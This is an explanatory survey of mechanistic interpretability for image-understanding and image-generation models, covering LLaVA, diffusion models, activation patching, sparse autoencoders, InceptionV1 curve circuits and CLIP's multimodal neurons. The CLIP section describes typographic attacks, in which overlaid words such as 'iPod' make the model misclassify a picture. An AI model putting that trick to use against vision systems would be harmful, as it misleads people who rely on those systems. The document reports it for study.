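# Mechanistic interpretability of image understanding and image generation in multimodal models with access to weights and code

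## How models that see and draw are built, and what their weights expose

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, change some of them and measure how the output changes, whereas an ordinary test looks only at inputs and outputs. Much of the early work, from about 2017 to 2020, was on image classifiers, and most of the work after that was on language models. Multimodal models, which handle images and text together, came later and have still been studied less.

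A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a question and produces a text answer. A diffusion model usually takes a text prompt and produces a picture. A unified model does both with a network that is entirely or mostly shared.

A running model consists of weights, code and activations. The weights are the numbers produced by training. They stay fixed afterwards, and a developer can publish them as a file. The code determines how to divide the picture, in what order to apply the weights to it, and when to stop. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input, and they are lost when the run ends unless somebody saves them. A researcher with the weights and the code can compute every activation for any input, while one with only a chat window can't compute any. Other forms of access allow researchers to compute some of them.

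### One image through a vision-language model

LLaVA-1.5 is one of the simplest VLMs to understand. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it largely from existing parts. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the question is "What animal is this?"

The code first resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. These go into the vision encoder of CLIP, a 24-layer transformer that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder outputs one vector for each patch, but each vector also contains information from other patches because the encoder's layers mix information between them.

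An adapter then converts each vector into a visual token, which has the same size as the language model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at its input). In LLaVA-1.5 the adapter is a small two-layer network and the only part that the developers trained from scratch, according to *Imp* (2024). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes the input to the language model as $X = [E_A; E_T]$, where $E_A$ holds the 576 visual tokens and $E_T$ the embeddings of the words in the question. The language model, Vicuna, has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It applies the same operations to visual tokens and word embeddings.

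The last layer produces a vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the final position of the question. The model also holds an unembedding matrix, with one row $\mathbf{w}_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is

$$z_t = \mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{h},$$

in the notation of *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. If "cat" has the highest logit, the model will normally print "cat", append it to the input and compute the next token. Experiments on VLMs very often come down to a logit like this one, or to the difference between two of them.

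Some newer models keep this design but change how the vision encoder connects to the language model. Google's Gemma 3 takes images at 896 by 896 pixels, which makes 4,096 patches. It averages neighbouring patch vectors until 256 remain, then applies a single linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each block of two by two patch features into one visual token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Because the image enters at several places, altering only the visual tokens at the input does not remove it. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder and feeds pixel patches to the language model, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports, so methods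 designed for a separate encoder cannot be applied to it.

Some of Gemma 3's behaviour also comes from its code rather than its weights. Its encoder accepts only square pictures of one size, and squeezing a wide photograph into that square can make text unreadable or small objects disappear. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Pan & Scan, which addresses this by cutting the picture into equal crops and resizing each one for the encoder. Pan & Scan runs only at inference, and users can switch it off. Studying the weights would not reveal it, and two people with identical weights could get different answers about the small print on a poster.

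### One prompt through a diffusion model

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the code adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and the network has to predict that noise. The usual training loss is $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

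To generate an image from the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", a text encoder, which in many models is CLIP's, first turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The code also generates a random array of numbers, called the noisy latent. A latent is a compressed version of a picture. Stable Diffusion denoises latents because they are much smaller than pictures, while DALL-E 2 worked on the pixels. At each denoising step, the network receives the current latent, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise. The code then removes part of that noise. After the last step, a separate decoder expands the latent into pixels.

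A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, but its activations change from step to step. A claim about what a layer does is therefore incomplete without the steps for which it holds.

In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) trace how the denoising network has changed. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent and enlarges it again, with cross-attention layers that carry information from the prompt vectors to image positions. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), combined several text encoders, and adopted rectified flow, a training method in which the network learns the direction from noise towards the picture. In an MM-DiT, text and image have separate streams of vectors, and shared attention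 passes information between them in both directions. The prompt vectors, which stay fixed throughout a run in the U-Net, change from layer to layer in an MM-DiT, giving researchers a second set of activations to explain.

Unified models combine image understanding and generation in more than one way. Some add image tokens to the output vocabulary of a language model, which then produces a picture token by token, as it would a sentence, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Others keep a diffusion component and condition it on the hidden states of a language model instead of the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. In either design, the model may use the same hidden states to answer questions about a red cube and to draw one, so experiments can test whether the same internal parts do both. Few researchers had tried this by early 2025, and Lin and colleagues left unified models out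 of their survey because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all the networks above are transformers, wholly or in part, and transformers have a structure that suits this sort of study. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, set it out as follows. Each token position has a vector, and each layer adds to that vector without overwriting it:

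$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step of layer $\ell$. The running sum is the residual stream. Unrolled over all layers, the equation shows that the final vector equals the input embedding plus everything the components added on the way. Since a logit is a dot product with that final vector, a researcher can split the score of "cat" into one contribution per component (leaving aside the normalisation steps, which rescale the contributions).

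The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes, for each position, a set of weights over the positions available to it, takes the weighted average of what it extracts there, and adds the result to the stream. In LLaVA a head might carry information from the patches on the cat's ear to the last word of the question. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. The MLP sublayer works on each position by itself and computes

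$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ in the middle. The entries of the vector after $\sigma$ are the neurons.

Some recent models use full attention in only some of their layers. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention keeps a compressed running state and doesn't produce a table of weights between positions, so the usual method of inspecting that table applies directly to only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers.

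A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, that responds to one recognisable property, such as a curved edge or the colour red. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or weakening the feature changes the behaviour associated with that property. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes can be whole heads and MLP sublayers or single features, and its edges are the paths along which information travels between them. Circuits are seldom complete, and by the survey's estimate a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

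### Observing, changing and reading

Observation is the least demanding use of open weights. A researcher runs the model, saves its activations and looks for patterns in them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on those activations to predict some property, such as whether a pictured animal is furry. Another is the logit lens, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as applying the model's own output head to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, to see which words that state already makes most likely. Both tools show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

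That requires changing something. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. The following numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard.

Two photographs show the same kitchen floor, one with a cat on it and one with a dog. The question is "What animal is this?", and the measure is the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". The cat picture scores +4 and the dog picture −3. The researcher runs the dog picture again, but at one attention head, at the last word of the question, swaps in the output that this head had on the cat picture. Everything downstream then runs as usual. The score rises from −3 to +1.2. The share of the gap that the swap recovers is

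$$\frac{1.2-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = \frac{4.2}{7} = 0.6.$$

One vector, at one position, has closed 60% of the distance between "dog" and "cat".

In the reverse test, the researcher runs the model on the cat picture but swaps in the head's output from the dog picture. The score drops only from +4 to +2.6, a fifth of the gap. The two results can be consistent because the tests measure different things. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* calls the first procedure denoising, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer, and the second noising, which tests whether the answer needs that component. If other heads carry the same information, this head can be nearly sufficient but far from necessary. A study that reports only one of the tests doesn't show whether a component is both.

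Ablating the head on the cat picture might leave a score of +3.1 if its output is replaced with the average, and +1 if it is replaced with zero. The second score probably exaggerates the head's importance, because the later layers may never have received a zero there in training and can fail for that reason alone. Barez and colleagues point out that the recovery ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two unpatched scores are close together.

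Some properties of a model can be read from its weights without running it. Each row of $W_1$ is the pattern that one MLP neuron responds to, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The dot product of that column with a row of $W_1$ in a later layer gives the strength of the direct connection between the two neurons. Its dot product with a row of the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of the corresponding word. An attention head's weights determine what it would copy from a position if it attended there. These results are attractive because they do not depend on the choice of test pictures.

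The weights alone don't determine where a head attends or whether a neuron fires, because both also depend on the input. The weights also don't come with labels. Individual neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP are at least meaningful units of the computation, since $\sigma$ acts on each separately. The coordinates of the residual stream lack even that status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same model with entirely different coordinates. Reading weights works best when the parts at each end of a connection already have a known meaning, but single neurons often have no single meaning.

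### Superposition, and the tools it led to

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or, more generally, dimensions.

For example, a toy network with two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which a nonlinearity that cuts off negative values turns into 0. Each feature therefore comes through cleanly on its own. When the second and third are active together, they interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This interference stays low as long as features rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is hard to interpret on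 its own. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own. Even so, interpretability tools are largely based on superposition.

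If features are directions and only a few are active at once, one can try to recover them by training an additional network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $h$, encodes it as a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and decodes the list back into an approximation of $h$. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h),$$

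averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises feature strength, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero; $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

A transcoder has almost the same formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TC}} = \lVert h^{\mathrm{out}} - (W_{\mathrm{out}} z + b_{\mathrm{out}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{in}}).$$

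Here $h^{\mathrm{in}}$ is the input to an MLP sublayer and $h^{\mathrm{out}}$ is its output. An SAE reconstructs its own input and so describes a state of the network, whereas a transcoder predicts $h^{\mathrm{out}}$ from $h^{\mathrm{in}}$ and so approximates a step of the computation. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders lets a researcher trace how one feature affects another across layers. Attribution graphs, which map these influences for a single input, depend on this replacement.

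*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that standard SAEs are "fundamentally unable" to isolate the updates through which visual and language information interact. That seems too strong, since one can fit SAEs before and after a layer and estimate how the first SAE's features affect the second's. However, the estimate passes through the original nonlinear MLP, so it may hold only near the input used to make it.

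Both tools produce approximations, and the error can be large. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features may be dead (they almost never activate). Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. Cross-layer transcoders are a variant whose features can write to several later layers. When researchers used them to replace every MLP in an 18-layer language model, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Barez and colleagues, who collect these figures, add that a plain probe has beaten SAEs at detecting a concept known in advance. The main reason to use SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to look for.

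SAEs have only recently been applied to VLMs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reported that nobody had yet done so. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) has since trained SAEs on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

### Why pictures are harder than sentences

Most of these methods took their present form on language models, whose input is already divided into words. An image patch has no ready-made name. It may hold half an eye and some wallpaper, and there is no dictionary for looking up its vector. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) gave a language model a single visual token, with no others around it, prompted it for a description, and used the probability of the top-ranked word to measure how much recognisable content the token held. A probability close to zero counts as no significant visual information. The test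 is sensible but narrow, because a picture's content may lie in the arrangement of its patches rather than in any single patch.

The number of image tokens also makes patching harder. In the setup of *CoVeR* (2026), one picture becomes 729 tokens in LLaVA-OneVision, 391 in Qwen2.5-VL and 300 in Qwen3-VL. Patching every image position at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, takes 576 × 32 = 18,432 runs of the model for one picture. A ten-word sentence, at one token per word, would take 320. Researchers therefore patch image tokens in groups, such as all those that cover a cat, and must decide beforehand which tokens belong to each group.

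Patching also needs a second input that differs from the first only in the property under study. In text, this can be as easy as replacing "Paris" with "Rome", but images offer no equally obvious small change. Adding random noise to the cat destroys it, but the resulting image may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and odd activations may reflect the noise more than the missing animal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* credits Golovanevsky and colleagues with a better method, semantic image pairs, in which an edit turns the cat into a dog and leaves the scene alone. However, a dog has a different outline, covers different patches and casts a different shadow, so the edit changes these as well as the species.

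Image generation also makes the effect of an intervention harder to measure. A VLM's answer has a logit, so the effect of patching an activation is the difference between the logits with and without the patch. A diffusion model outputs hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so researchers must first choose a number that represents a result such as "the cube came out red". Pixel comparisons count harmless changes, such as the cube moving slightly to the left, as differences. If another model judges the image, its mistakes affect the measurement. Generating an image also takes many passes through the network, so the effect of an intervention at one denoising step can fade or grow by the final image.

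## Curve detection in the InceptionV1 image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The practice of explaining visual behaviour from a network's weights started largely with this model, although it is not multimodal, since it takes no text and generates no images. A group mostly at OpenAI published the work from 2020 onwards in the online journal *Distill*, as a series called the Circuits thread. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that people can understand both the features in a network and the weights that connect them. The series' most thorough case study is of a family of ten neurons that respond to curved edges.

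InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer slides small grids of weights across the previous layer's output and does the same calculations at every position in the image. In this literature, a "neuron" is one of these calculations, and its output is a map with one value per position. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero, and a neuron fires where its value is positive. The ten curve neurons are in layer mixed3b, only a few layers from the pixels.

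### Testing what a neuron responds to

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) begins with feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. A program starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The calculation runs backwards through every layer below the neuron, so it needs the weights. The images produced for these neurons always showed curves, even when the program was also set to make the images varied. The researchers take this as causal evidence, since the program only adds what makes the neuron fire more.

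A synthesised image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly. The neuron might respond weakly to something else, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones. The group therefore took one neuron, 3b:379, and examined its full range of activations on ordinary photographs, where it fires for about 11% of them. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came from good curves, weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle, and the most negative values from curves facing the wrong way.

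Cammarata still saw no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output when activations were weighted by size and frequency. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that activation's exact contribution, and turned the results into a picture. The pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the article calls the neuron a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. This description is a little generous because the pictures are made from the neuron's own inputs and weights. They can show that curve-like inputs made the neuron fire, but they are poor independent evidence that the photograph contained a curve.

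Drawings are better evidence than photographs of what a neuron detects, because the researcher knows what is in them. Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers drew plain curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness had little effect. The neuron responded more weakly to sharp angles, and its response grew as the researchers rounded the angles into arcs. When they rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

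The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so these neurons detect curves, but not robustly.

### Reading the weights

None of this explains how the neuron computes its response. For that the researchers turned to the weights. Before the next layer, the output of a neuron at one position is, in simplified form,

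$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{k}\sum_{p} W_{k,p}\,x_{k,p}\Big),$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons in the earlier layer, $p$ over the 25 positions of a five-by-five window, $x_{k,p}$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at position $p$, and $b$ is a constant. A positive weight $W_{k,p}$ means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

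Suppose the later neuron detects an arch, the upper part of a circle. The left side of an arch slopes upwards, its top is level and its right side slopes downwards. The neuron receives input from three line detectors, one for each slope, at three positions in the window, with the left and right positions lower than the top one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the detector matching the arch's slope at each position gets a weight of +2, the other two get −1, and $b$ is −3. A line detector outputs 1 when its line is present and 0 otherwise.

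| In the window | Left | Top | Right | Sum, including $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete arch | +2 | +2 | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| An arch with its right side missing | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A level line across the top | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A cup shape through the two lower positions | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

This neuron fires only when several line detectors respond to lines at the right angles in the right places. A broken arch produces a weaker response than a complete one. The upside-down curve produces the most negative sum, as it did in the photographs.

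The real weights follow the same plan with more parts. The curve neurons in mixed3b take most of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, and some from line detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the five-by-five grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation were negative all along the same curve. The later neuron thus adds up evidence that the picture contains a short piece with the right orientation at each point along its preferred curve.

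These grids are somewhat simplified. In this part of InceptionV1, the signal passes through a narrow layer that mixes neurons at each position separately, then through the five-by-five layer. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two layers' weights together, which leaves out the ReLU between them. They also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

### The handwritten replacement

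In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote the curve-detection algorithm by hand, which they should have been able to do if they understood it. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one author chose the weights without looking at the original network. The handwritten circuit, which has around 50,000 parameters, starts with filters that respond to edges at particular angles, combines them into rough lines, builds lines and small curves from those, and then builds full curves.

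The ten curve neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the neurons that feed them. Explaining one orientation therefore explains most of the others, so researchers did not have to work out 50,000 numbers separately. Shah estimates that this reduces the work about fiftyfold.

The researchers compared handwritten and original neurons on drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten ones "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Neel Nanda writes in his list of research problems, *200 COP in MI*, that the researchers put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but he doesn't quantify "mostly". Shah also rates the result highly but notes that, unlike the original, the handwritten version wasn't robust to colours and textures.

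That omission matters because photographs are full of colour and texture. The replacement is strong evidence that the authors understood how the network computes shape, but much weaker evidence that they understood everything the neurons do on real pictures. Still, few interpretability results have passed such a demanding test. It is fairly easy to produce a convincing explanation of a circuit, but a wrong explanation would probably not have yielded working curve detectors.

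### Can synthesised images be trusted?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) argues that the images synthesised by feature visualisation can mislead. This weakens the evidence that the neurons detect curves only to a limited extent, because the photographs, the drawings and the handwritten circuit support the same conclusion without relying on that method.

Misleading synthesised images are a more serious problem for the rest of the network. Circuits researchers commonly label each neuron with its synthesised image and then use the labels to interpret the weights between neurons, so one wrong label leads them to misinterpret every connection to or from that neuron. *Curve Detectors* argues that a synthesised image together with a sample of photographs is usually enough to understand the basics of a neuron family. This is plausible in the early layers, where anyone can draw a test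 picture of a curve. Making a test set for a dog-head neuron takes much more work (Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model).

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) compared the images that most excite a unit in InceptionV1 with those that most inhibit it. The two sets looked related in early layers, but the pairing seemed arbitrary in later layers. A researcher can therefore interpret a negative weight onto a curve neuron, because curves facing the other way inhibit it, but may struggle to say what inhibits a neuron deeper in the network.

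### Ten neurons out of a whole network

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say that the basics were clear at first glance and that the rest of the time went into detail. They also used the same tools to study a feature that nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This finding is some evidence against the criticism that researchers only find what they already expect.

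It is less certain whether other networks contain the same circuits. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence anecdotal. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested single units in an image classifier much as neuroscientists test cells. Many units responded selectively to the curvature of an object's boundary, and the responses of some were close to those of exemplar neurons in V4, a visual area of the primate brain. These findings support the claim that curve detectors are common, but not that different networks build them from the same connections.

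Later researchers tried to reduce the manual work by pruning, which means deleting connections while preserving the behaviour of interest. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) modelled its approach on the Circuits thread. More recent work has moved from single features to whole categories. Andrade (2025) found circuits that kept on average 90.9% of the unpruned network's score on "circuit substitution accuracy", a measure of how well a circuit preserves the function of the category unit. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reported circuits that reached 85% of the full score with a median of 5% of the connections.

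In the second study, however, the score often rose as connections were pruned, with a median peak of 188% of the full network's score. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and pruning removes some of the competitors. A circuit that scores higher than the network it came from isn't a faithful copy of it, so a high score here is weaker evidence of understanding than the handwritten curve detectors were. Pruning also finds only the connections, so researchers still have to work out what they compute.

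### The detectors that single neurons hid

*Curve Detectors* claimed that the ten neurons together cover every orientation, but its plots showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. The article suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill these gaps. Double curve neurons are a mild case of a problem that Olah and colleagues had already called a major challenge, which is that some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

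In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the network's early layers. Some of the resulting features matched known curve neurons, and others responded to curve orientations between those the known neurons covered. The network represents these other orientations across combinations of neurons. The earlier account of the ten neurons still holds, but they are only part of curve detection in that layer.

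The autoencoder didn't separate everything cleanly. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features: two single curves and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. In those, it weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. That supports her suspicion, but it means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. She describes the paper as "a very early report" built on examples, and it leaves open whether the same splitting works throughout the network.

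Gorton also found that the weights alone were not enough to reproduce the original model. The PyTorch version of InceptionV1 in the software library she used differed slightly from the TensorFlow original in one normalisation step, which significantly altered the model's behaviour. She had to correct the code before she could compare her features with the original neurons.

### Why direct reading is harder in transformers

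The curve neurons were unusually easy to interpret, partly because they are close to the pixels and researchers had already named most of their inputs. Most importantly, the image affects which neurons fire, but not the convolution weights between two positions. In the invented example, an upward slope on the left always contributes +2, whether the photograph shows a clock or a cat.

In a transformer, an attention head adds to position $i$ the sum

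$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(X)\, W_{OV}\, h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}(X)$ determines how much it copies from $j$ to $i$, and the head calculates it afresh for each input $X$. The effective connection between the two positions is $\alpha_{ij}(X)\,W_{OV}$. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0.6 for one photograph and 0.02 for another, the same pair of patches has a connection thirty times stronger in the first. No fixed grid like the one for curves exists to plot.

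Researchers can still read the fixed matrices, but the connections don't run between named neurons. They usually run the model on one picture, record the attention weights and treat them as constants. This makes the connections readable again, but only for that picture.

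## Concepts and written words in CLIP's image encoder

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures from the internet. Training moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

The measure of closeness between a picture $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors,

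$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle v_I, v_t\rangle}{\lVert v_I\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

This turns CLIP into a classifier without further training. A user encodes one sentence per category, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and most of the accuracies below were measured this way.

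Many later models reuse CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA, the encoder's errors reach the language model. Add-ons called IP-Adapters use CLIP's image features to let a diffusion model take a picture as part of its prompt.

CLIP's image encoder comes in convolutional and transformer versions. The interpretability tools used on InceptionV1 worked on a convolutional version with few changes, but the transformer versions needed new tools.

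### Neurons that respond to a concept

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) mainly studied a mid-sized convolutional CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. For neurons near the end of the image encoder, they examined synthesised images, as well as the dataset pictures and the pictures of English words that activated each neuron most. One neuron fired for photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

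The name "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience, where a 2005 study found human neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same celebrity. The name is slightly misleading for CLIP, because its image encoder receives only pixels. The encoder learned to recognize written words because it was trained to match images with captions. Goh and colleagues suggest that this training also led it to form visual versions of the abstract topics that language models represent.

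The researchers classified a random sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several things that each made sense, and 6% remained unexplained. These classifications are the researchers' own judgements, so the 76% figure mostly shows that interpretable neurons are common.

One of the neurons studied more closely responds to Donald Trump. Researchers labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations related to him. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

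A neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading. A neuron for part of Africa fired most strongly for flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. OpenAI's summary also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and another neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Single neurons account for only part of what CLIP represents. Most of the people it recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction in activation space or some more complicated structure. Still, a linear classifier that used an average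 of only three neurons per category put the correct ImageNet category among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time.

CLIP's response to written words also makes it easy to fool by adding text to an image, which is called a typographic attack. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported that CLIP also mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it for an iPod. One neuron in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank.

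That neuron is part of the mechanism. Both the written word and the object raise its activation, so later steps cannot distinguish the two from that activation alone. This doesn't explain how information about the written word reaches the neuron, which in the transformer versions of CLIP is a question about attention.

### Splitting the image vector into a sum

A transformer version of CLIP adds a vector, the class token, to the patch vectors. Attention heads carry information from the patches into the class token, and a matrix $P$ then maps the class token's final state into the space that images and captions share.

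Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, apply the residual-stream sum to the class token. Since $P$ is linear, the image vector is a sum too:

$$v_I = P h^{0} + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

with every term taken at the class token. The attention terms split further, by head and position:

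$$P\,\mathrm{Attn}_\ell=\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,\ell,h},\qquad c_{i,\ell,h}=\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\;P\,W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\,h_i^{\ell-1},$$

where $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to position $i$, and $h_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at that position. With the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values for one picture, the split is exact.

Each $c_{i,\ell,h}$ lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so its dot product with the vector for "a triangle" gives how much one patch, through one head, added to the image's score for that phrase. InceptionV1 had no space shared with text, so researchers had to interpret its neurons using synthesised images and hand labelling.

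Suppose the shared space has only two dimensions. The text "a red object" has the vector (1, 0), and "a triangle" has (0, 1). The picture shows a red triangle and is divided into two patches. The model has two heads. All the numbers are invented.

| | From the triangle patch | From the background patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) |
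| Everything else | | | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Image vector | | | (0.9, 0.8) |

The picture's unnormalised scores are 0.9 for "a red object", of which head A supplies 0.7, and 0.8 for "a triangle", of which head B supplies 0.6. Adding up the columns instead gives each patch's contribution to the scores, which is (0.7, 0.6) for the triangle patch and (0.1, 0.1) for the background patch.

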